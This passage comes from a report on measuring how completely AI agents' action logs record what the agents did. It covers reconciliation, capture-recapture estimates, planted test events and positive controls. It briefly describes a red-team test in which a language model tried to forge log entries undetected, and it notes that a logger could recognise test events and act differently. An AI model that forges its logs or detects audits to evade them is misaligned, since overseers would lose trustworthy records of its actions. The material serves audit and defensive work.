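Exemptions can also hide real changes. In one log, the raw comparison showed that a failed test had become a passed one, but an exemption for shortened outputs suppressed the warning. Auditors should therefore count exempted differences and report them separately.

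### Tool calls missing from SWE-agent's logs

The comparison also uncovered a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, or sends a call with an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks again, but logs neither the reply nor the rejection.

GPT-5.5 made 412 tool calls in 28 runs, and SWE-agent's logs lacked 37 of them, spread over 19 runs, so completeness was 91.0%. SWE-agent had rejected 35 of the missing calls, 21 because they came in replies with several calls and 14 because they had an unacceptable argument. Dai and colleagues could not explain the other two. SWE-agent never ran the rejected calls, so completeness is at least 99.5% if the reference population includes only calls that ran. An auditor who wants to know what the agent attempted needs the 91.0%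 figure, because it counts rejected calls as well.

The size of the gap also depends on the model. In the comparison, misleading omissions or labels appeared in 4 of SWE-agent's 28 logs with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 of 28 with GPT-5.5. A completeness figure for a harness may therefore no longer hold after the operator changes the model, even if the logging code stays the same. SWE-agent produced 31 of the 33 misleading logs found among 365 unaltered logs from all five harnesses.

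### The provider's copy and the adversarial tests

The operator of the test system could have altered the independent record. To check for this, Dai and colleagues asked the model provider for its own stored copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs with fixed rules. Every copy matched the proxy's byte for byte and led to the same findings.

Because each copy was requested from the provider by its identifier, this check would reveal a call that someone had altered or invented in the proxy's record, but not one that someone had deleted along with its identifier. To find deleted calls, an auditor would need the provider's full list of calls for the account. Providers' copies may also be incomplete. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned only 426 of 584 calls, although all 426 matched.

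The comparison would miss any call a harness made to a model without using the proxy. In the same 84 runs, the researchers blocked every other network route, and no outside connection succeeded.

They also gave a language model the matching rules and the independent record, and asked it to add one false entry to each of 100 logs without being detected, in two rounds of 50. The original program caught 65 of the 100. The researchers fixed the weakness after the first round, and the repaired program caught all 50 attempts in the second round. However, the repaired program also flagged 2 of 21 clean logs from one harness, while the original had flagged none. One attacking model and two rounds are too few to conclude that no weakness remains.

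All of this concerns coding tasks of at most seven minutes in a controlled environment. An office agent that runs for weeks and uses a dozen outside services has more boundaries to monitor.

### Certificate logs and internet scans

For about a decade, researchers have compared Certificate Transparency's public certificate logs with independent records. Anyone can build such a record by connecting to servers across the internet and collecting the certificates they present, without help from the logs' operators.

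In 2016, when most certificate authorities could still choose whether to log, VanderSloot, Amann and colleagues (2016), in *Towards a Complete View of the Certificate Ecosystem*, combined eight sources and found 17.0 million valid certificates. The logs held 90.5% of them. But the logs were one of the eight sources, and 6.8 million certificates appeared nowhere else. Those certificates count as found in both the numerator and the denominator, which inflates the figure. The published counts also allow other comparisons:

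| Reference population | Certificates | Share in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Found by any source, including the logs | 17.0 million | 90.5% |
| Found by at least one source other than the logs | 10.2 million | 84.1% |
| Found by Censys, a search engine that scans internet addresses and popular sites | 6.4 million | 76.4% |
| Found by scanning domains under .com, .net and .org | 2.4 million | 97.0% |

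The measured completeness of the same logs therefore ranges from 76% to 97%, depending on the second record. Even the 84.1% figure is probably too high, because one of the other sources was a scan of websites whose names came from the logs.

The average also hides large differences between classes of certificate. The logs held every certificate from Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority, but lacked 29.6% of those from GoDaddy. They lacked 4.3% of certificates for addresses beginning with "www", 20.8% for those beginning with "mail" and 50.8% for those containing "vpn". VanderSloot and colleagues suggest that Google's web crawler, which supplied many of the entries, rarely came across mail and VPN servers.

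The scans had even larger gaps. Censys found only 38% of the 17.0 million certificates, partly because one internet address can host many websites, and the server uses the website's name to choose which certificate to return. When the researchers left out the name, only 35% of the sites that had accepted a connection returned the same certificate as they had with it.

In the reverse direction, 44% of the logged certificates did not appear in any scan. *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* (2024) notes that not every logged certificate is in use on a server, so absence from the scans does not show that an entry is false. A second record with large gaps can reveal omissions from a log, but it provides little evidence about whether the logged events occurred.

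*In Log We Trust* (Gasser, Hof and colleagues, 2018) repeated the comparison in October 2017 and found 109.8 million of 128.1 million certificates in the logs, or 85.7%. This isn't necessarily a decline from 90.5%, because the two comparisons counted certificates differently. The 2017 scans found only 32.8 million distinct certificates, so the study apparently counted a certificate once for each domain that used it. The logs also don't accept self-signed certificates, which no authority has issued, and these made up about 14.6% of the total. Excluding them would bring the logged share close to 100%.

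Coverage was low for services other than websites. Gasser and colleagues checked certificates from scans of mail, file-transfer and chat servers in 2015, leaving out any that websites also used. The logs contained between 2.0% and 3.5% of the remaining certificates, depending on the service.

These studies also show how easily errors in scope and matching occur. The blog Insufficient Coffee (2016) reported that the gap between Censys and the logs had shrunk, partly because its previous comparison had left out seven logs. A log may also contain a preliminary version of a certificate, the final version or both (Li, Lin and colleagues, *The Invisible Side of Certificate Transparency*, 2021). The two versions have different formats, so comparing hashes of whole files would miss matches. Counting entries can overstate the number of certificates, because the same certificate can be in several logs.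 *A Call to Reconsider Certification Authority Authorization (CAA)* (2024) collected 5.4 million certificates from the logs, of which about 4.6 million were unique.

The tool an auditor uses to search a log can also miss entries. Li and colleagues tested five services that search the certificate logs on behalf of website owners. None returned every logged certificate for all the websites tested, and for some websites even the combined results of all five were probably incomplete. An auditor who relies on a search tool could wrongly conclude that entries are missing from the log, so it is safer to work from a full export.

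Chrome began requiring logging for all new certificates in April 2018. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) lists Certificate Transparency as supported or enforced in all five browsers it compares. According to *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI*, it is safe to assume that any certificate a browser receives is in at least one log. This is inferred from the browsers' rules, not measured, and it doesn't extend to mail servers or VPNs.

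### Gaps, owners and privacy

A completeness figure from reconciliation is always relative to the second record. Suppose all ten unconfirmed entries in the email example describe real emails, and the agent sent 90 more by a route that neither the harness nor the gateway records. The agent sent 1,100 emails in total, and its log contains 950 of them, or 86.4%. The auditor would still measure 94%. An accurate report would therefore give the result as "94% of the emails in the gateway's log" and list the known routes that avoid the gateway.

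The owner of the second record may also gain from tampering with it, as the firm's IT department may with the gateway's log. Even without dishonesty, both records can miss the same entries. If they are stored on one disk and it fills up, they will lose the same emails and still match.

Finally, a second record duplicates sensitive information. The proxy that Dai and colleagues used stores everything that passes between the harness and the model, which in an office could include contracts, medical details and passwords. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the second writer keep only the fields needed to reach a verdict, with limits on access and retention. For the email policy, those fields would be the time, the sending program, the recipient, the attachment's hash and the shared identifier.

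Keeping less data makes some errors harder to resolve. If a gateway stores only a hash of each message, an auditor can still match identical texts. But if one system adds a line break, the hashes will differ, and the auditor won't be able to tell a harmless formatting change from an altered message. One compromise is to keep the full text for a few weeks, run the comparison during that time, and then delete everything except the hashes and the unresolved cases.

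## Estimating the actions that no log recorded

Reconciliation cannot count actions that are missing from both records. If some component numbers every action, the auditor can count these actions by counting the missing numbers. Otherwise, the auditor has to estimate their total from the overlap between incomplete logs. This method is called capture-recapture, and biologists developed it to count animals they could not catch all at once.

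### Counting gaps in a sequence

Suppose the mail gateway numbers every email from the agent's account, starting from 1 each month, and the agent's log records those numbers. If the highest number in the March log is 1,000 and the log contains 940 different numbers, 60 emails have no entry and the log is 94% complete. Sardianos and colleagues would also use gaps to trigger live alarms, which could pause an agent's next consequential action until a person approves it.

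The gap count is too low if the newest entries are missing, for example because an outage removed the last 50. If entries disappear independently, each with a 10% chance, an average of only 0.11 are missing after the last surviving entry. But outages remove runs of entries. In simulations, Theodoro corrected a gap count for the expected number of entries missing at the end, and when entries disappeared in blocks of 12, none of the resulting 95% intervals contained the true number. The simplest remedy is for the gateway to give the auditor its latest sequence number at the end of the period.

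Restarts can make the numbers ambiguous. *Signed Syslog Messages* (Kelsey, 2010) describes a standard for signing log messages in which the numbering begins again at 1 after each reboot. Readers can use a separate session number to identify which reboot a message belongs to, but a device that can't guarantee that this number will increase always reports 0. A gap may also be harmless. If a device divides its messages among several recipients, a number missing from one recipient's log may belong to a message sent to another, and some databases skip a number when a transaction fails.

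Counting gaps also fails if actions can bypass the counter, or if a firm runs several agents that share no counter. The auditor then needs another method.

### The overlap between two logs

Suppose an agent takes $N$ actions. Log A contains $n_A$ of them, log B contains $n_B$, and $m$ are in both. If the logs miss actions independently, log A should contain the same share of log B's actions as of all actions:

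$$\frac{m}{n_B} \approx \frac{n_A}{N} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat{N} = \frac{n_A\, n_B}{m}$$

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. *Counting the uncounted* (Hjort, 2026) credits it to C. G. J. Petersen, who used it in 1896 to estimate how many young plaice were entering a Danish fjord.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, and logs A and B independently record 900 and 800 of them. They share 720, so the estimated total is 900 × 800 / 720 = 1,000. Together the logs contain 980 different actions, which leaves 20 that neither recorded. The auditor can also calculate those 20 by multiplying the 180 actions only in log A by the 80 only in log B and dividing by the 720 in both.

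The estimated completeness of log A is 900 / 1,000, or 90%. Reconciliation would give the same figure, because log A contains 720 of log B's 800 actions. Capture-recapture adds an estimate of how many actions both logs missed, but it doesn't improve the completeness figure for a single log.

The estimate tends to be too high when the overlap is small. Chapman's correction reduces this bias:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{(n_A+1)(n_B+1)}{m+1} - 1$$

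In the example above, the correction changes the result by less than one action. It makes a larger difference when the logs share very few actions, although neither estimate is reliable then. If two logs contain ten actions each and share only one, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate is 100 and Chapman's is 59.5. If they share none, the Lincoln-Petersen formula divides by zero, while Chapman's gives 120.

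### Confidence intervals

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would contain the true number in 95% of repeated uses, if its assumptions hold. To calculate one, the auditor needs the estimate's variance, which Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, give for Chapman's formula:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}} = \frac{(n_A+1)(n_B+1)(n_A-m)(n_B-m)}{(m+1)^2(m+2)}$$

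In the example, the variance is about 27.7 and its square root is 5.3. The interval extends 1.96 times 5.3 in each direction, from about 990 to 1,010.

Such symmetric intervals work poorly with small counts. Suppose two logs contain 30 and 20 actions and share 10. Chapman's estimate is 58, with an interval from 39.6 to 76.7, which starts below the 40 different actions already in the logs. *Small Sample Inference for Two-way Capture Recapture Experiments* (2023) explains that the estimate's distribution is skewed, so these intervals contain the true number less often than they should. Doerfler and colleagues prefer an asymmetric interval for this reason.

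### When both logs miss the same actions

Suppose instead that an outage removes 100 of the 1,000 actions from both logs, and each log records 90% of the remaining 900. Each log contains 810 actions, and 729 appear in both. The estimated total is 810 × 810 / 729 = 900, so a log that is 81% complete appears to be 90% complete.

The confidence interval does not reveal the error. It runs from about 893 to 907, which is narrower than the interval in the first example, even though that one was correct. The large overlap makes the logs look more complete than they are, and it also narrows the interval.

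Independence can also fail without an outage, if some actions are harder to record than others. Suppose both logs record all of 500 easy actions, and each independently records half of 500 difficult ones. Each log then contains 750 actions, 625 of which appear in both, and the estimate is again 900, although the true total is 1,000.

According to *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, the estimate is too low if appearing in one source makes appearing in the other more likely, and too high if it makes it less likely. A backup log that records actions only when the main log fails would therefore make the estimate too high. With only two logs, the auditor can't test for either kind of dependence, as *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* notes.

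An auditor can make two logs independent by collecting one of them as a random sample. Doerfler and colleagues used this approach to study cancer recurrence in Atlanta, where reviewers checked the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients against a registry. For an AI agent, a gateway that the auditor controls could record each action with a 10% chance. If the agent's log contains 900 actions and the sample contains 10 that the log lacks, the estimated total is 900 + 10 / 0.1 = 1,000. The interval is wide, from about 941 to 1,059, because the sample contains so few missing actions. But the auditor stores only a tenth of the firm's private data, and faults in the agent's logger can't affect which actions the gateway picks. The method still can't detect unlogged actions that bypass the gateway.

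### Adding a third log

A third log can correct for an outage that affects the first two. Suppose it independently contains 600 of the 1,000 actions in the outage example, including 60% of those the outage removed. The first two logs together contain 891 actions, and on average about 535 of these are also in the third. Treating the first two as a single log gives an estimate of 891 × 600 / 535, or about 1,000 actions.

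Log-linear models generalise this idea. With three logs, each action belongs to one of eight groups, depending on which logs contain it, and the auditor can count seven of them. The model expresses the logarithm of each group's expected size as a sum. The sum has a constant, a term for each log and a term for each pair of logs that tend to catch or miss the same actions. Those seven terms use up all seven counts. An eighth term, for an interaction between all three logs, is usually set to zero, which gives

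$$\hat{n}_{000} = \frac{n_{111}\; n_{100}\; n_{010}\; n_{001}}{n_{110}\; n_{101}\; n_{011}}$$

where $n_{110}$, for example, is the number of actions in the first and second logs but not the third.

Setting that term to zero assumes that the association between the first two logs is equally strong among actions in the third log and among actions missing from it. The missing actions include those nobody recorded, so the seven counts cannot be used to test this assumption. In *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) point out that models can fit the observed counts equally well and still give completely different totals.

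Hjort's data on killings in Guatemala from 1978 to 1995 illustrate the problem. Three organisations' lists identify 47,803 victims. If the lists are independent, the estimated total is 138,576 (interval 135,794 to 141,453). Hjort prefers a model with two adjustments for dependence between the lists, which gives 127,314 (interval 124,341 to 130,415). The formula above gives about 395,000 for the same counts. Its exact fit to all seven counts is not evidence that the estimate is right, because a model with seven adjustable terms can fit almost any seven counts.

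Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues therefore argue that statisticians should justify the assumption from knowledge of how the lists arose, and publish no estimate if they can't. For civilian deaths in the Kosovo war, they had four lists with 4,400 names. Under the usual assumption, the estimate was 16,941 deaths, with an interval from 5,304 to 28,579. They preferred to assume that two of the lists were independent, because the organisations behind them had interviewed refugees from similar regions without trying to include or avoid each other's witnesses. The estimate was then 9,691 deaths, rising to as high as 12,942 when they allowed for a moderate association between those two lists. An auditor who publishes an estimate of missing actions should also report how much it changes when the assumption is relaxed.

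### Experience in other fields

Epidemiologists use capture-recapture to estimate how many cases a disease register has missed. For example, *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* applies Chapman's formula to measure a register's completeness. A common problem is that one source passes cases on to another, as when a clinic refers a patient to a hospital. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) shows that such referrals can seriously bias log-linear models, even with several sources. Logs have the same problem if one program copies its entries into another's log.

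In software inspection, several people search the same document for defects, and the overlap between their lists indicates how many defects remain. These estimates tend to be too low. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found underestimates, and proposed correcting them with a factor based on past experience. An operator could calculate a similar factor by comparing earlier estimates with a full count, but it would hold only while the logs kept failing in the same way.

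Process miners estimate something different, namely how many kinds of behaviour a log doesn't show. *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (2025) uses the Chao1 estimator, which ecologists developed to count unseen species. In its simple form, it is

$$\hat{S} = S_{obs} + \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}$$

where $S_{obs}$ is the number of kinds in the log, $f_1$ the number that occur once and $f_2$ the number that occur twice. Many kinds that occur only once suggest that others have yet to appear. If a log shows 40 kinds of behaviour, of which 8 occur once and 4 occur twice, the estimate is 48 and the log is 83% complete in this sense.

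The Chao1 estimate of completeness can be 100% for a small log because, by chance, no kind of action appears in it exactly once. A faulty logger that writes every entry twice would have the same effect.

In most of these applications nobody knows the true number, so the estimates' accuracy is hard to judge. *Evaluating a Targeted Minimum Loss-Based Estimator for Capture-Recapture Analysis* acknowledges this problem with its estimates of HIV cases in San Francisco. With AI agents, a researcher can build a test system that counts every action.

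### A test with a known answer

Theodoro built such a system and published the method and pass mark before the main test. Two programs replayed recorded sessions of AI agents at work on tickets. They shared no counter, and only one sent its requests through a gateway. Both acted on a service that kept a full list of actions, which the estimator never saw. The estimator used three incomplete logs:

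- the telemetry that the two programs wrote about their own actions
- the access logs of the gateway and of the server that received the other program's requests
- the end state, meaning the data and outgoing messages that remained when the run was over, each with a note of the last action that wrote it

The end state lacked about 40% of the actions, because later actions had overwritten or undone their effects. The other two logs each reached storage through a relay, a program that forwards log data. In each run of the main test, Theodoro shut down both relays together and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later, so the losses were real rather than simulated. Each run contained 316 to 353 actions. On average, the telemetry lost 19% of them, the access logs lost 30%, and 6.8% were in none of the three logs.

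The estimator treated the telemetry and access logs as one log, because the same outage affected both, and compared them with the end state:

$$\hat{N} = \text{actions in any log} + \frac{\text{only in the end state} \,\times\, \text{only in the other logs}}{\text{in both}}$$

It also widened the confidence interval when sessions differed more than chance would explain, as they do when an outage removes entries in blocks.

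The interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs, or 97.1%. To pass, the lower end of a 95% interval for this share had to be at least 90%, and it was 94.4%. But Theodoro had planned 300 runs and excluded 23 for technical faults. If all 23 count as failures, the share falls to 269 of 300, or 89.7%, with an interval from 85.7% to 92.6%. That result would miss the pass mark, although the true share could still be 90% or higher.

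Most of the exclusions came from late calls or slow starts on the laptop that ran the test, especially while its battery was nearly empty, so they probably had little to do with the estimator. Twenty of the 23 excluded runs left a full record, and the interval contained the true count in 19 of them. Including these runs would bring the total to 288 of 300, although Theodoro did this calculation after seeing the results.

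| Method, over the 277 runs | Intervals or counts that contained the true number | Average error in actions |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate with the end state | 269 | −0.5 |
| Estimate without the end state | 10 | −54.3 |
| Sequence gaps, corrected for the tail | 34 | −21.2 |
| All different actions in the three logs | 2 | −22.6 |
| The programs' own telemetry, taken as complete | 0 | −63.2 |

The estimator needed the end state because its only other sources were two logs that had failed in the same outage, as in the example where the estimate was 900 for 1,000 actions.

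The estimate was closer to the true count than the gap count was in 223 of the 277 runs. Theodoro cautions that the gap count also used less information, because it drew only on the numbers on surviving requests and not on the end state. A plain Chapman estimate from the same logs was about as accurate as the main one, with a typical error of four actions. The main method's advantage was mostly that its wider interval reflected the uncertainty better, since the Chapman interval contained the true count in only 250 runs.

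The 277 runs were also less independent than they seem. Each drew 24 sessions from one of three pools of 72, so the same sessions appeared in many runs. Theodoro could not rule out that this overlap was large enough to undermine the pass.

### Failures that the estimate doesn't reveal

In four earlier studies, Theodoro recorded complete logs of live agents, simulated losses, and then estimated the true count using a log-linear model with automatically selected pairwise terms. When the losses fit the model and the identifiers were exact, about 95% of the model's intervals contained the true count. Under other conditions, far fewer did.

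| Problem | Intervals that contained the true count | Without the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Entries matched by what the action did, office tasks | 89.3% | 94.8% |
| Entries matched by what the action did, infrastructure tasks | 40.1% | 94.6% |
| Actions inside scripts that no log listed separately | 75.9% | 94.6% |
| All entries from one script lost together | 46.9% | 95.2% |
| 20% more loss among actions that the end state can't show | 18.7% | 95.2% |
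| Loss in blocks of 12 actions | 55.9% | 95.2% |

Inexact matching pairs the entries of different actions that did the same thing, and this false overlap looks like dependence between the logs. Identifiers help only if the logs use them correctly. When Theodoro duplicated 5% of the entries in all three logs, only 9.4% of intervals contained the true count.

Scripts were a problem because the agent used them so much. Once it had a tool for running scripts, it used them for 86% of its 1,283 actions, while Theodoro had predicted at most 30%. A second model used scripts for 97% of its actions, and only 20% of the intervals estimated for it contained the true count. The estimate indicated missing actions in nearly every trial, but it had also done so without scripts, so this result couldn't show that an entire route was invisible.

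Loss that depends on the action is harder to notice. For example, the telemetry and access logs may be more likely to lose actions that someone later undoes. The end state doesn't show those actions either, so they disappear from all three logs and the estimate is too low. With 20% more loss among such actions, the intervals were barely wider than usual. With 80% more loss, over 90% of the intervals contained the true count again, but only because their average width had grown to about 1,900 actions.

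Widening the interval can correct for the effect of blocks. In a second set of simulations of office tasks, a method like the one in the live test raised the share from 56.6% to 95.2%, with intervals 2.5 to 3 times as wide. The method did not correct for losses that made all three logs of a session unreliable at once.

### Six conditions for relying on an estimate

Theodoro concludes that six conditions must hold, and that an auditor must check them in the system's design because the auditor can't tell from the estimate when they fail. The review begins with a map of the processes that start actions, the routes those actions can take, and the path each log takes to storage.

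1. **No usable counter exists.** The reviewer looks for a component that numbers every action, either where it starts or where it takes effect. If there is one, counting gaps is better than estimating.
2. **Entries match exactly.** The reviewer checks that the harness or its software library assigns each action an identifier that the model can't change, and that the logs keep it. The end state often has no identifier, so the reviewer should also check how many actions look alike.
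3. **At least two logs list every action on every route, and no log loses a batch as a unit.** A reviewer can run a script with 25 harmless actions and look for 25 entries in each log. Reading the logger's settings should show whether it sends all 25 together.
4. **One log is of a different kind.** The reviewer asks what could make each log lose entries. Two telemetry logs that pass through the same relay don't meet this condition, but telemetry and the end state may.
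5. **The actions that the other logs lose together are as visible in that different log as the rest.** The reviewer compares the kinds of action an outage would remove with the kinds that later actions overwrite or undo.
6. **The interval allows for loss in blocks.** The reviewer reads the statistical method and checks that it doesn't treat each lost entry as a separate accident.

The fifth condition is the hardest to check. In the live test, the end state showed 44% of the actions from the first fifth of a session but 81% of those from the last fifth. The estimate still worked because the sessions started at different times, so each outage affected a mixture of early and late actions. Across all runs, the end state showed 59.6% of the actions that both other logs had lost and 60.4% of the rest. If every session had started at the same time and the outage had removed only the first fifth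 of each, the estimate would have been too low by about one action for every three lost.

An auditor who doubts this condition can allow for some dependence between the logs. After the test, Theodoro let the odds ratio between the end state and the other logs range from 1 to 1.5. The resulting intervals contained the true count in 271 of the 277 runs and were about 40 actions wide on average, compared with 33 for the original method.

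Theodoro provides a small program that checks parts of the map, such as whether all the logs arrive by the same path. The program can't check whether the map is accurate, so a route the operator forgot to list would be missing from the review as well as from the logs.

All this evidence comes from one author and, for the live test, one test system. Theodoro works on a commercial AI gateway but used only open-source components. He published the code and data so others can repeat the analysis. The live test included no scripts, so it assumed the third condition instead of testing it. Nobody deliberately deleted or forged entries during the test, but an operator that controls the identifiers could do both.

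Even when all six conditions hold, the estimate gives only the number of missing actions, with an interval about 32 actions wide. It can't show whether a particular email is among them. The method is best suited to estimating how much a faulty logging system loses, for example when an operator wants to know whether a repair has worked.

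## Testing a completeness figure before trusting it

An auditor can also test a log by causing a known number of test actions and checking how many have an entry. The auditor knows the total without relying on any log, so the calculation needs no assumption about how several logs overlap. It does assume that the logger is as likely to record a test action as a real one.

### Planting events

To test the email agent's log, an auditor could take these steps:

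1. List every route by which the agent can send an email, such as a direct tool call, a script, a retry or a task handed to another agent.
2. Write test emails for each route, address them to mailboxes that the auditor controls, and put a different reference number in each.
3. Have the agent send them at random times, in quiet and busy periods and during deliberate failures.
4. Count the emails that arrive.
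5. After a waiting period chosen in advance, export the log and look for an entry with all the required fields for each email that arrived.

The auditor should count the emails that arrive, rather than the emails requested, because a language model doesn't always follow instructions. If the auditor asks for 100 emails and the agent sends 97, counting requests would make three log entries seem missing, though those emails were never sent. Refused actions leave no effect to count, so for those the auditor can replay recorded tool calls that the policy forbids. This fixes the number of attempts but leaves the model out of the test.

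Many load-testing programs wait for each answer before sending the next request, so they send almost nothing when the logger stalls. As a result, few planted events fall in the seconds when losses are most likely. Shaw avoided this by sending requests at random times set in advance, whatever the service was doing. Shaw also shut the service down before reading the log, so that no late entry could change the count.

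A test only covers the types of event it includes. The service would allow every call in Shaw's main fault tests, so the results don't show whether the log keeps records of refused calls when the database crashes.

Tests with deliberate failures measure the loss per failure, which the auditor must convert into a loss per action. If each crash erases 20 entries and the system crashes three times in a month with 100,000 actions, the log loses 60 entries, or 0.06%. Planting more events does little to improve this estimate, because the estimate depends mainly on how often the system crashes.

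### How many events to plant

If the log contains all $n$ planted events, the highest loss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 independent trials without a miss, the loss rate could still be 1%, because a logger with that loss rate would pass the test about 5% of the time. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a month, its log might then miss 100 of them. Ruling out a loss rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 2,995 trials.

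| Loss rate to rule out | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss (approximate) | Events needed with no misses, if the log keeps or loses them in blocks of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 470 | 3,588 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 | 2,370 | 17,964 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,740 | 35,940 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,400 | 359,472 |

The last column matters because outages usually remove several consecutive entries. Suppose the auditor plants 3,000 events in a continuous stream, and the log keeps or loses them in blocks of 12. The stream then carries roughly the weight of 250 independent trials, and a perfect result rules out only loss rates above 1.2%. More generally, if events come in groups of $m$ and $\rho$ measures how closely the events in a group share the same fate, from 0 to 1, the effective number of trials is

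$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With groups of 12 and a $\rho$ of 0.5, the 3,000 events count as about 460 independent ones. Statisticians call the denominator, here 6.5, the design effect. In the live test of capture-recapture, many runs replayed the same sessions. Theodoro estimated a design effect of 2.92 for that test, so its 277 runs counted as about 95 independent ones. The estimate was imprecise, and the design effect could plausibly have been 7.5, which would reduce the count to about 37.

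The easiest remedy is to space the planted events far enough apart that no outage can remove two of them. Then 2,995 events are again enough to rule out a loss rate of 0.1%. This doesn't work for scripts that pay 25 refunds in a second, so the auditor should count each of those scripts as one trial.

A test that allows no misses can also reject a logger that meets its claimed completeness. Suppose a supplier claims 99.8% completeness and its log really loses only 0.1% of events, half as many as the claim allows. With 1,497 planted events, the log has a 78% chance of missing at least one and failing the test. With 10,000 planted events, the auditor can allow up to 12 misses and still rule out a loss rate of 0.2%, and the same log will pass about 79% of the time.

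### Why a high rate says little about one hidden act

A log that lacks one of 10,000 actions is 99.99% complete. If an auditor picks 500 of those actions at random and looks for their entries, the chance of picking the unlogged one is 5%. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to check 9,500. If ten actions are unlogged, an auditor who checks 500 will still miss all ten 60% of the time.

A program that compares the log with an independent record can check all 10,000 actions, so sampling is necessary only when a person has to do each check. In that case, it is better to check every action of the types that someone would benefit from omitting, such as emails to the press or refunds above a certain amount, and to sample the rest.

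Planted events are even less useful for detecting a single hidden act. If someone at the firm removes the entry for one embarrassing email, the entries for 3,000 planted emails will still be there, because nobody had a reason to remove them. Planted events can expose a general rule for omitting entries, but only if some of them match the rule. For instance, if the harness skips the entry for every email to a press address, the auditor needs planted emails to an address that looks like a newspaper's.

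The harness must be unable to recognise the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced their emissions only while the tests lasted. A logger could do the same if planted orders had numbers beginning with "TEST". Recognisable events can also distort the result without any dishonesty. Many companies filter test traffic out of their logs, so the auditor would count losses that don't affect real customers.

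Planted events should resemble real ones in size, wording, timing and route, and the people who run the logger shouldn't know which events are planted. Somebody at the firm usually has to know about the test, to prevent harm and correct the accounts afterwards. The auditor can keep the list of planted events secret and give the firm only a hash of it, which the firm can later use to check that the auditor didn't change the list.

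Making planted events realistic takes work. Dai and colleagues needed five rounds of repairs before a language model could no longer pick out their altered logs. An auditor could run a similar check by mixing planted requests with real ones and asking a colleague or a model to tell them apart.

### Positive controls

A program that reports every event as present is right 99.8% of the time on a log that is 99.8% complete. An auditor can easily write such a program by accident. An inner join, a common database operation, returns only the rows that have a match in both tables, so an auditor who uses one to combine a log with a delivery list and then counts unmatched rows will always find none.

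A positive control guards against this. The auditor creates a gap of known size and checks that the measurement detects it. Deleting 20 entries from a copy of the log tests only the matching program, while switching off the logger for a minute during a planned test checks the whole procedure, including the export. Shaw's control with delayed writes also checked the whole procedure, but only for missing decisions. Shaw acknowledges that the checks for duplicate records, invented records and broken chains had no such control.

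The control also gives a detection rate. If the program finds 18 of 20 known gaps, the estimated rate is 90%, though with so few gaps the true rate could be anywhere from 68% to 99%. If the program then reports 40 missing entries in the real log, the best estimate of the total missing is about 44.

A check should also do better than a trivial rule. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) applies this idea to whether an agent's records are sufficient to explain a particular decision. Its 64 synthetic cases combine eight kinds of record with eight conditions. The evidence is complete in one condition, and some of it is missing or contradictory in the other seven. The records are sufficient only if they establish everything the question requires, such as who acted, on whose authority and under which policy.

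| Rule for accepting the records | Cases accepted | Cases accepted wrongly | Share of all 64 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 64 | 56 | 87.5% |
| Accept if there is a trace of the agent's steps | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| Accept if a record has a valid format | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| Accept if there is a ledger, such as a hash chain | 40 | 32 | 50% |
| Accept if four standard kinds of document are present | 8 | 0 | 0% |
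| Accept nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% |

A low rate of wrong acceptances isn't enough, because the rule in the last row achieves one while also rejecting all eight good cases. The four-document checklist made no mistakes, but this is weak evidence for checklists because one set of rules generated both the gaps and the correct answers, and real records have less tidy gaps. Solozobov's own method also judged all 64 cases correctly, but only 56% of the individual properties. The benchmark tests whether the records of a decision are sufficient, which is closer to record fidelity than to action coverage, and it doesn't estimate how often real records are insufficient.

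### Fixing the rules in advance

A tester who chooses the rules after seeing the results can make almost any figure look better. Dai and colleagues chose every rule for one set of tests before the logs existed, so later adjustments can't explain why their program flagged none of the 84 clean logs. Testers should write down every matching rule, exemption and reason for exclusion before anyone sees the data, along with the result that would count as a failure.

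Exclusions need care because a run in which the logger loses everything can look like a broken test. Before the live test, Theodoro identified two grounds for exclusion that the outage itself could cause: an empty log file and a relay that delivered no access-log entries. Dropping such runs would remove the worst losses from the result. The plan therefore required a second figure that counted every excluded run as a failure, so the study reports both 269 of 277 and 269 of 300. None of the 23 excluded runs was excluded on either of those grounds.

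A test that follows a written plan can still pass by luck. In Theodoro's first study, the one set of random losses named in the plan gave a result of 94.0%, above the pass mark of 90%. Over 30 new sets, the result was 89.3%, just below the mark. A supplier that reports a single successful test may also have been lucky, so buyers should ask how many tests it ran.

Testers should also follow the rules when they are inconvenient. Dai and colleagues had decided that people must agree with at least 80% of a sample of their framework audit's verdicts. People agreed with 26 of 33, one short of the threshold, so the researchers based no claims on the verdicts that this sample covered.

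An operator can use a trusted timestamp to prove that it wrote its rules before the test. But it could timestamp ten sets of rules and later produce the most favourable one, just as a firm with two logs could choose which to show. Giving the rules to the client or a public registry before the test prevents this.

### What assurance standards add

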